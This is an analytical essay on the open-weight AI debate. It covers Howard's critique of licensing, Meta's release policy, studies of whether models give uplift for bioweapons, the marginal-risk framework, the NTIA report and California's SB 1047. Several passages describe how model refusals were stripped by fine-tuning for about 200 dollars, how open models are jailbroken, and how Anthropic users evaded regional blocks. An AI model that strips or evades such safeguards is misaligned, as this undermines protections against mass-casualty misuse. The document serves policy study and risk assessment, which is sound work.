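1. Nobody can build a general-purpose tool that is incapable of harm, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model. A law that requires the model itself to be safe will therefore end up keeping the public away from it, behind a narrow service such as ChatGPT.
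2. People who have the whole model can do far more with it than people who have only the service.
3. Rich organisations can train their own models, and criminals or hostile states can steal them. So the law leaves full access to the wealthy and the unscrupulous.
4. If AI is powerful enough to threaten civilisation, those groups could become more powerful than any state.
5. Very large differences in power have historically led to violence and to the subjection of whole societies.

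Howard concluded that licensing could itself cause a catastrophe and might be impossible to undo. He preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI, require developers to disclose information about their models, and keep development open so that many people could find and counter threats. The economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended the essay's "basic truths" in a post titled *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023).

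Howard's argument is a good one because it follows from the safety researchers' own premise. The more powerful someone expects AI to be, the more they should fear a handful of companies having all of it. The argument's first step is its weakest, because the scheme Anderljung and colleagues propose doesn't require developers to make harm impossible before publishing a model. It would leave models with no severe risk unrestricted. But the restrictions would tighten as models grew stronger, and Howard is concerned with those stronger models.

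The argument that giving everyone the same model produces a balance also assumes that defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers do. That may be true in software security, where defenders can patch the holes the AI finds. It is much less clear for a new disease, which one person might release and millions would have to defend against. Equal access to the weights also doesn't give everyone equal power, since a company with a hundred thousand chips can do more with them than a student with one chip.

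Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument but was more dismissive of the premise about powerful AI. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that debate about existential risk was premature until somebody could design a system that learned as well as a cat. Later that month he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a small number of companies in control of AI, an outcome he called the real catastrophe. Meta gained from openness, and according to the U.S. Senate letter LeCun had described open models as key to its commercial success. Several of the people who wrote the July paper worked for companies that stood to gain from limits, so neither side can settle the debate by citing the other's commercial interests.

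On 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the non-profit Mozilla published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023). The signatories, who included LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, agreed that people can abuse open models, but said the same of closed ones and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They wanted open models to support independent research, make developers more accountable and help new companies compete. They also feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power.

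The signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to believe that only tight proprietary control can protect society. This was a fair response to some of the public rhetoric, but Seger and colleagues had argued only for withholding certain future models and looking for other ways to share the benefits. The statement did not specify when a model would become too dangerous to publish, so people could sign it without deciding that question.

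Cullen O'Keefe, who had helped lead the work on *Frontier AI Regulation*, answered Howard about a year later. He said, correctly, that the paper had acknowledged each of Howard's major points. *Frontier AI Regulation* had warned that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse its control over AI, and that industry could bend the rules in its own favour. It had proposed powers to stop companies from abusing their dominance, and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. O'Keefe conceded that the paper should have discussed centralisation more, but denied that he and his co-authors had overlooked it, since he and several of the others had written about it elsewhere.

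His reply rebuts the charge that the paper neglected these dangers, but it does not fully answer Howard's argument. The paper gives each danger a paragraph near the end, as a side effect for a regulator to manage, whereas Howard considers the distribution of power the main question. O'Keefe also had a fair complaint. At a seminar in July 2023, the authors had asked Howard whether he would still want to publish an AI system that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the vote. Howard replied that AI was not like an atomic bomb, without saying what to do if he was wrong.

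Neither side had fully addressed the other's worst case, and each thought the other's mistake would be permanent. A developer can publish a withheld model later but can't retrieve a published one, which favours waiting. Howard would answer that companies and governments rarely give up power. His fear is reasonable, but it applies more to a broad and lasting licensing system than to a twelve-month delay for a few models.

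### Meta after 2023

Zuckerberg gave his fullest defence of publishing weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), which came out on 23 July with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. He argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that Meta could afford to give them away because its business did not depend on selling access to AI. He doubted that keeping models closed would stop rival states from getting them, since those states are good at espionage and could carry the weights off on a small drive.

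Zuckerberg also argued that if everyone has similar models, large institutions with more computing power can use theirs to check individuals who mean harm. Altman had told Steven Levy something similar in 2015. This fits awkwardly with Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power, because it relies on big organisations staying much stronger than everyone else to keep open models safe, and he also recommended open models as a way to stop such organisations from becoming too strong.

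Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed in kind and publishing it no longer seemed responsible. In February 2025, about twenty months after the senators had asked for its guidelines, Meta published a more definite policy in its *Frontier AI Framework*. It would not release a model that Meta itself judged to pose a high risk of helping with certain cyber, chemical or biological attacks until it had reduced the risk.

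In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was closer to a change of emphasis, although a large one for the best-known advocate of open models. People who had followed only his 2024 essay took it as a reversal.

Meta kept the weights of its next flagship model private, a model whose launch Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Commercial motives could explain that decision as easily as safety could. Either way, it exposed a weakness in the hope that publishing weights would prevent control of AI from being concentrated, because developers who had built on Llama depended on Meta's willingness to keep publishing and had no claim on its next model.

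They could keep using the Llama weights they already had, and Meta did not abandon open releases. On 10 August 2026 it published the weights of another model, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026), and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models. Meta now publishes some models and withholds others, as Seger and colleagues recommended, but they also wanted governments to check the company's choice when the stakes were high.

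## The bioweapons evidence, from the 2023 hackathon study to the 2026 trial

Biological weapons were the most concrete danger that researchers cited in 2023 when they argued for limits on publishing weights. A pandemic can kill millions of people before a vaccine arrives, and a chatbot with broad scientific knowledge might help someone without the necessary training start one. To test this, researchers need to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's ability to do something harmful when given a model. That means comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only what existed before, such as web search and textbooks. The early studies left out that comparison, and the later ones that included it have been too small to settle whether models provide uplift.

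### The hackathon

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, described a hackathon they held at MIT. They recruited 17 people from the Boston area, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant played a bioterrorist who was open about his aims, and had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The organisers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it would be unlikely to cause another pandemic.

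Participants put their questions to two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. One was Meta's chat version, with its refusals in place. The other, nicknamed "Spicy", was a copy that an outside developer had spent about 200 dollars fine-tuning to answer anything. Gopal and colleagues had then spent another 20 dollars training Spicy on some virology papers, but they said this made no noticeable difference.

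The organisers asked participants to admit their aims because they were interested in future models with near-perfect safeguards. They expected even Llama 2's imperfect safeguards to hold against anyone who announced plans for mass murder, and the model did nearly always refuse. Spicy rarely refused. No participant got all the information needed to obtain the virus, although one came very close, and the models' invented facts and citations wasted a lot of time. The organisers could get all the missing information from Spicy in under an hour, but they had already worked out the answers from published papers.

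The study showed that cheap fine-tuning makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, as *BadLlama* also showed that month. It did not show how much a compliant model would help a terrorist, because no group used web search alone. Gopal and colleagues answered that models make information quicker to find and easier to understand, and that later models would do this better. They did not claim that models supply information people could not get elsewhere.

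The 2023 hackathon study proposed making developers liable. A developer who published a model's weights, or failed to protect them from theft, would have to carry insurance and pay for any catastrophe the model contributed to, whoever had caused it. Premiums would be low for a model with no knowledge of biology and would rise with a model's abilities.

### The missing comparison

In early November 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, a long critique of this research, on LessWrong, a forum that many people in AI safety read. 1a3orn checked every citation about biological weapons in Seger and colleagues' paper on open-sourcing highly capable models.

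The critique called for evidence both that models provide information people can't easily get in other ways and that a lack of information is what stops people from making these weapons. 1a3orn illustrated the second point with nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

Hardly any of the citations passed. Several led to Anthropic, which had tested its models with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours. The company judged that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than the internet alone could, and that the effect was small but growing fast. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that within two or three years models might be able to fill in all the missing steps. 1a3orn accepted that this was some evidence, but Anthropic had not published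 the data, so nobody else could check the finding.

The only experiment among the citations was an earlier exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. It had no comparison group using a search engine, and its paper did not discuss how much the students could have found online. Several other policy papers cited the same exercise as evidence of danger. 1a3orn found that the new hackathon study also lacked a search-engine group.

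1a3orn also challenged the argument from convenience by imagining that nobody had invented good web search until 2020. Researchers could then have written the same paragraph about Google, which also saves people from hunting through journals, and few readers would have taken it as a reason to ban search engines.

Open Philanthropy had funded most of the groups involved. 1a3orn suggested that either the design of the experiments contained an innocent oversight or the funder wanted research to cite in support of a policy it had already chosen. The truth might lie between these explanations.

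The criticism of the method was correct. In the discussion that followed, one member of the hackathon team accepted that, without a comparison group using a search engine, the study could not support the claim that existing open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts. The team stood by its main point about more capable future models.

1a3orn was less fair about the policy papers' claims. Seger and colleagues had not claimed that existing models were too risky to publish. But they were asking governments and developers to act fairly soon on a forecast, and the experiments they cited could not have produced evidence against it. A study that finds a chatbot answers dangerous questions, but has no comparison group, provides very little evidence about whether the forecast is right.

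### RAND's planning exercise

In January 2024, RAND published a study with a comparison group, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). RAND recruited 15 teams of three people to play the attackers, and each team planned one of four kinds of biological attack. All the teams could use the internet. For each kind of attack, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot, so RAND could compare their plans with those of teams that had only the internet (Walsh, 2024, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

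None of the attack plans was viable, and all scored between "untenable" and "problematic", according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, an online summary. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack.

This is weaker evidence for releasing weights than it sounds. When every plan fails, it is hard to tell whether a chatbot helped a little. There were only a few teams per scenario, so one unusually able member could also matter more than the chatbot did, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their results were sensitive to who was on each team. Walsh pointed out that RAND had tested only whether people could write a plan, so its stronger public claim that language models do not increase the risk of an attack may have gone too far. The chatbots also still had their safeguards, and although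 the teams could try to get around them, someone with downloaded weights would not have to.

### Exam scores and Anthropic's precaution

By 2025 the leading models were outscoring specialists on written tests of biology. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a candidate gets credit only for picking all the correct ones and no others. Experts averaged 21.1 per cent on the text-only questions in the July 2026 version, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), while the better open-weight models now score above 50.

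These scores make it harder to argue that models lack relevant knowledge. But they are a poor measure of uplift, because an expert wrote each question in the right technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

Anthropic had to decide on similarly incomplete evidence when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, required stricter precautions, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic applied these precautions because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached this threshold.

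"Could not rule out" means that Opus 4 did too well on Anthropic's tests for the company to show that the model was well short of the threshold. Anthropic required such evidence before it would use lighter precautions. It had not found that Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold, and it expected further testing to help decide. The decision to use stricter precautions is therefore good evidence that Anthropic took the possibility seriously, but only modest evidence that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon.

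The precautions included filters for questions about weapons and tighter security to prevent theft of the weights. Neither works for a developer who publishes the weights, so such a developer could follow the same rule only by withholding the model or leaving dangerous biology out of its training data.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much better experiment, which included Opus 4. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates, carried out real work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual filters for dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 had only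 the internet, with AI tools blocked.

Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in gene therapy as the product. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to choose. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three central tasks as their main measure of success.

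Four of the 77 people with models managed this (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would succeed. Because so few people did, they calculated that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

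Access to a model appeared to help with smaller steps. In the cell culture task, where participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

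Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that people with AI are about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that the true ratio has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range if the statistical model's assumptions are right. Because the range includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 2, the trial doesn't show that the AI models helped, but it doesn't rule out a doubling either. The researchers put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5 per cent. This is suggestive, but they chose the analysis after they knew that the main result was uninformative, so it deserves less trust than one fixed in advance.

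These data are consistent with both RAND's statement that the models had no measurable effect and Anthropic's that a worrying effect was not ruled out. In much of the public argument about biological risk, people have quoted one of these statements as if it refuted the other.

The trial does count against the more dramatic expectations of 2023. It took place about two years after Amodei's testimony, at the early end of his forecast, and the models still left gaps. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

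The trial also provides some evidence on 1a3orn's two tests. Five people completed the central tasks without AI, so ordinary web resources can do at least part of what a model does. Most people in both groups failed despite having plenty of information, which suggests that lack of practical skill is a large part of the obstacle. 1a3orn had doubted that research in this field could produce a reassuring answer, and this trial came fairly close to one. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological threats.

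A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into a single project. But a real attacker might have more time or some training, and would have newer models. The trial used models from mid-2025. If open models trail closed ones by four months, as Mozilla estimates, anyone could download a comparable model by around the end of that year. No trial of this size has yet tested how much 2026 models help novices in a laboratory.

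### Open-weight models in 2026

Governments have published less about biology than about hacking. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI noted that people who run it on their own machines can bypass its safeguards. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrated on hacking.

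In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI published a more detailed comparison of its first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models. On the VCT's text-only questions, GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Beam both scored 52, and Kimi K3 scored 50.5. On a companion test about laboratory work with human pathogens that might be used as weapons, all 13 models scored between 48 and 61 per cent. A score of 31 per cent would beat the median expert.

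The models differed much more in how often they refused. Given 398 high-risk biological requests that a model should refuse, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 per cent, Beam 64.6 per cent and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3 per cent. None of the other ten refused more than 36 per cent. So a person using most of these models would not need to remove the refusals to get some kind of answer, although the test did not measure whether the answers were correct or useful.

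Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific background, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, the virus Gopal and colleagues had used, and a specialist marked the plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

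The trial can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. It had no group with only the internet, the same omission 1a3orn had complained about three years earlier, so nobody can tell whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well with a search engine. The company also described the sample as too small for statistical significance. Averages and medians may be the wrong measures too, because a single capable attacker could cause a pandemic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research attributes most of the deaths in his estimate for open-weight models to a small chance of a very lethal outbreak.

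Reflection AI left out the internet group because it wanted to measure the marginal risk of Beam over existing open-weight models such as Kimi K3. That is a sensible comparison for a company deciding whether to publish one more model. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each release may look harmless while the total risk rises, and no developer has to measure the total. Beam's lower scores may also be partly due to its refusals, in which case the advantage would disappear once somebody fine-tuned them away.

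### Suspicious use of Claude

All these studies used volunteers who were pretending. In September 2026 Anthropic published some evidence about real users in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable it had found, not as typical misuse. Five involved researchers who had used Claude for advanced biology that could help someone develop a weapon, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

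The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic did not identify the researchers, their countries or the biological agents they had studied, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do. Anthropic did say that they had got round its regional blocks and had tried to "obfuscate the purpose of their research". A company can notice such behaviour only if it hosts the model. A single question about a laboratory technique may look the same whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme, but months of questions from an account that is hiding its location give an investigator much more evidence.

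The people in these cases were scientists, but most of the uplift studies had focused on novices. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so their trial gives little guidance on how much a model helps a specialist. WDBO, an American radio station, quoted Anthropic as saying that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence was no longer certain for its current models. The company now restricts a wide range of biological questions with both peaceful and harmful uses.

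Anthropic has a commercial interest in the disclosure, because it sells access to closed models and benefits when people see the value of monitoring them. It cannot count the cases it missed, and it did not establish that anyone was building a weapon or that Claude had made a difference. The bans were also less effective than they would have been a few years earlier, because a researcher who lost access to Claude in August 2026 could have downloaded Kimi K3 instead.

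## The NTIA report and SB 1047, two American decisions of 2024

In 2024 the federal government and California each considered limits on the release of powerful AI models, and neither imposed them. In July the NTIA, a federal agency, advised President Biden to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. In September California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse, whether or not they published the weights. Both debates involved a question that 1a3orn had raised about the bioweapons studies, which was what a model should be compared with.

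### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for answering it. The 25 authors were mostly academics, with some staff from organisations that favour openness, such as Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They defined marginal risk as the amount by which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. A full assessment has six steps, which they tried out on the use of AI to find security holes in software:

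1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find holes they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers need only one hole, while defenders have to close them all, and free tools have automated part of the search for years.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one hole does not expose everything, run the same search tools themselves, and pay outsiders who report holes.
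4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The authors knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model in this way. Keeping models closed might not help much either, because honest programmers also look for holes and a company would struggle to tell the two apart. ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted the same flaw in a sample of code.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Defenders can use models too, and researchers had already used one to improve a popular testing tool.
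6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence does not change dramatically as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. The sixth step is the most valuable because readers can learn from it what would overturn that conclusion.

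Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people and found a much higher marginal risk, which they judged considerable. Photoshop and face-swapping programs had long made such images possible, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But people can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and anyone can then use the fine-tuned model without special skill. The researchers still thought it was too late to stop the spread of the underlying models, which can run on a phone or laptop, and preferred action against the fine-tuned versions and the distribution of the images.

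They also chose one earlier study for each of seven threats and scored how fully it covered the six steps. Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The disinformation study, for example, had shown that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the probably much larger cost of distributing it through accounts that social media companies fail to catch. For biological weapons, they scored the 2023 hackathon, which did not include a comparison with the internet.

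Kapoor and colleagues stressed that a study can be incomplete without being flawed. They had not required the studies to compare open models with anything, and one study per threat is a small sample. Their result shows that the evidence of danger was weak in early 2024, not that the danger was small.

### Small additions and late evidence

Assessing only the risk that each new model adds can miss a large total increase. If each of ten successive models raises the yearly chance of some disaster to 1.1 times its previous level, no single release looks alarming, but the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high as it started. Reflection AI's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 has this weakness.

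The framework contains part of the reply. Its second step is to assess the risk without any open models, so an assessor who follows it would count the whole increase. Kapoor and colleagues also allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones. The right baseline depends on who is deciding. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of private disks, a developer who withholds another prevents very little. A government writing a rule for all developers might prevent the whole series of releases, so it should compare the series with a world without it.

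Timing is a harder problem because the best evidence of misuse comes from models that people are already using, and by then nobody can recall the weights. One response is to test the strongest closed models, assuming that open ones will match them later. This works only if open models lag long enough for a government to run the tests, make a decision and enforce it.

The framework has other limits, most of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. It also leaves out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative, so it did not address the most important case for people whose main worry was loss of control.

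### Why the federal agency chose monitoring

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to consult the public on open weights and report to the president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises presidents on communications policy, carried out the work. It requested public comment in February 2024, received 332 responses and held two public events. In July it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

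The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. NTIA considered the first two in some detail but said that systems in 2024 were too limited for it to discuss loss of control in depth.

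NTIA based its findings in large part on the public comments, which it used mainly as arguments and sources of evidence. It did not count them as votes or publish a system for weighting them. To support its claim that commenters generally agreed on a marginal-risk approach, it cited 17 of them as examples, ranging from Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

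Those who agreed on the method still disagreed about release. The software company Databricks thought developers should be free to publish weights, even for frontier models. The Johns Hopkins centre pointed to Evo, a biological design model. Less than a month after its release, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. The centre concluded that even if a developer leaves a dangerous ability out of a published model, others can add it later.

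NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies or smaller AI models, and beyond the risk from open-weight models already available. The last condition makes sense for a policy that can affect only future releases, but it can let risk accumulate through releases that each add a little. NTIA warned that its approach did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist.

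The report then compared three policies. Restricting weights might keep dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states, but could slow safety research, drive developers abroad and achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters thought the US Constitution's protection of free speech might cover the publication of weights. Promoting openness would help small firms and researchers, but would leave the government less able to notice and respond to new dangers. Monitoring would keep most of the benefits of openness and give officials time to learn, at some cost to taxpayers and the companies required to supply information.

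NTIA recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also thought a ban would prevent some of the research needed to learn whether restrictions were needed. In its fact sheet, NTIA described the recommendations more warmly, as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available.

The recommendation favored publication when the risks were uncertain. Developers could keep publishing while the government looked for evidence, and NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before it would restrict access to models. That was a reasonable default for the models of 2024, since NTIA judged that none of them gave people more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did. It is riskier when models are improving quickly, and NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify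 restrictions might arrive only after the models had been released.

### What would have justified action

To address this problem, NTIA proposed that officials choose one or more indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator, and prepare possible responses in advance. If an indicator crossed its threshold, officials would consider acting. Their options would include restricting access once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

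One indicator was what the best closed models could do, and another was the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. If Mozilla's 2026 estimate of about four months is right, the runway is now shorter than both estimates, and officials would need to prepare their response before the closed model appeared.

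NTIA illustrated the system with a sample grid for weapons. One axis showed how much education a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, and the other showed how hard the materials were to buy. Restricting weights was an option whenever the model would let someone without a doctorate make the weapon, unless that person would need both a master's degree and heavily regulated materials. In the remaining boxes, officials might control the materials instead or do nothing.

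NTIA offered the grid only as an example and left the actual thresholds to specialists. But the grid shows how much evidence the policy needed. Someone would have to establish what a hobbyist could achieve with a particular model, and even the 2025 trial with 153 novices was too small to settle that. NTIA also said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so its advice depended on building that capacity in time. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, six months after the report came out.

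### What SB 1047 required

California's Senate Bill 1047, by contrast, would have made developers responsible for finding and preventing severe risks. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than 100 million dollars. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

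No open-weight model was known to have reached the threshold. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens took Meta about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold, and a successor could easily have crossed it.

The bill was concerned with "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision, if the act would be a serious crime for a person to commit, and other similarly grave harms.

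Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. The developer would also have had to write a safety plan and publish it with any sensitive parts removed. The bill required the plan to include tests for critical harm and to explain how those tests accounted for later changes to the model, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

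Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

The shutdown requirement covered training, and any copies or derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company that had published weights would have had to be able to shut down the copies it ran itself, but not those other people ran on their own computers.

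Under SB 1047, anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than ten million dollars to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Unmodified copies, and copies combined with other software, would have counted as "derivatives" of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm, even if other people controlled them.

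The clause on smaller fine-tuning jobs counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the work used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations but cost more than ten million dollars. Read literally, this excludes the 200-dollar job that removes a model's refusals. The gap was probably a drafting mistake, since legislators seem to have wanted the original developer to remain responsible for cheap modifications. A developer could not have relied on it with much confidence, because the required tests had to cover fine-tuning of any size and the original model might still have "materially enabled" the harm.

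### Supporters, opponents and amendments

The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long worked on AI risk. Many people in AI safety saw the bill as the first serious chance to turn the proposals of 2023 into American law.

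*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of risks up to human extinction. The employees asked companies to let staff speak openly about danger, so the letter is evidence of concern inside the industry, but not of support for this bill.

AI companies were divided. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead. Anthropic asked for substantial changes in July, then told the governor in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain.

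Meta argued that the bill would make publishing weights an intolerable legal risk for developers. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that it would punish the original developer for what others did with a model. She also thought a shutdown requirement would make people reluctant to build on open models that might disappear. The liability argument is stronger, because a developer has no control over modified copies of published weights and a duty to prevent harm from them may be impossible to fulfil. Kapoor and colleagues had made the same general point in February, before most of the debate over the bill.

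Legislators amended the bill in response to several of these complaints, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions as late as 22 August. The June amendments clarified that the shutdown duty applied only to models a developer controlled. In August legislators added the ten-million-dollar threshold for fine-tuning, removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state, and replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care. They also dropped a proposed new regulator in favour of a nine-member board inside an existing agency, with one seat for the open-source community. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

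### Whether it would have banned open weights

News reports gave conflicting impressions of the bill. Michigan Public (2024) reported that it required a "kill switch", but did not mention that this applied only to copies the developer controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability as limited to models that companies "directly control", but the duty of reasonable care also covered derivatives controlled by other people.

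The final text of SB 1047 did not ban open weights. Its duties would not have applied to models below its thresholds, and a developer could have published a covered model that lacked dangerous abilities after testing it and completing the paperwork. Release would have been harder for a covered model that could help someone cause mass casualties but had been trained to refuse. A company might reasonably have offered such a model through a monitored service. It could hardly have published the weights and called the refusals a reasonable safeguard, because researchers had already removed Llama 2's refusals for less than 200 dollars. In practice, the bill would have forbidden releasing the weights of such a model unless the developer found a more durable safeguard.

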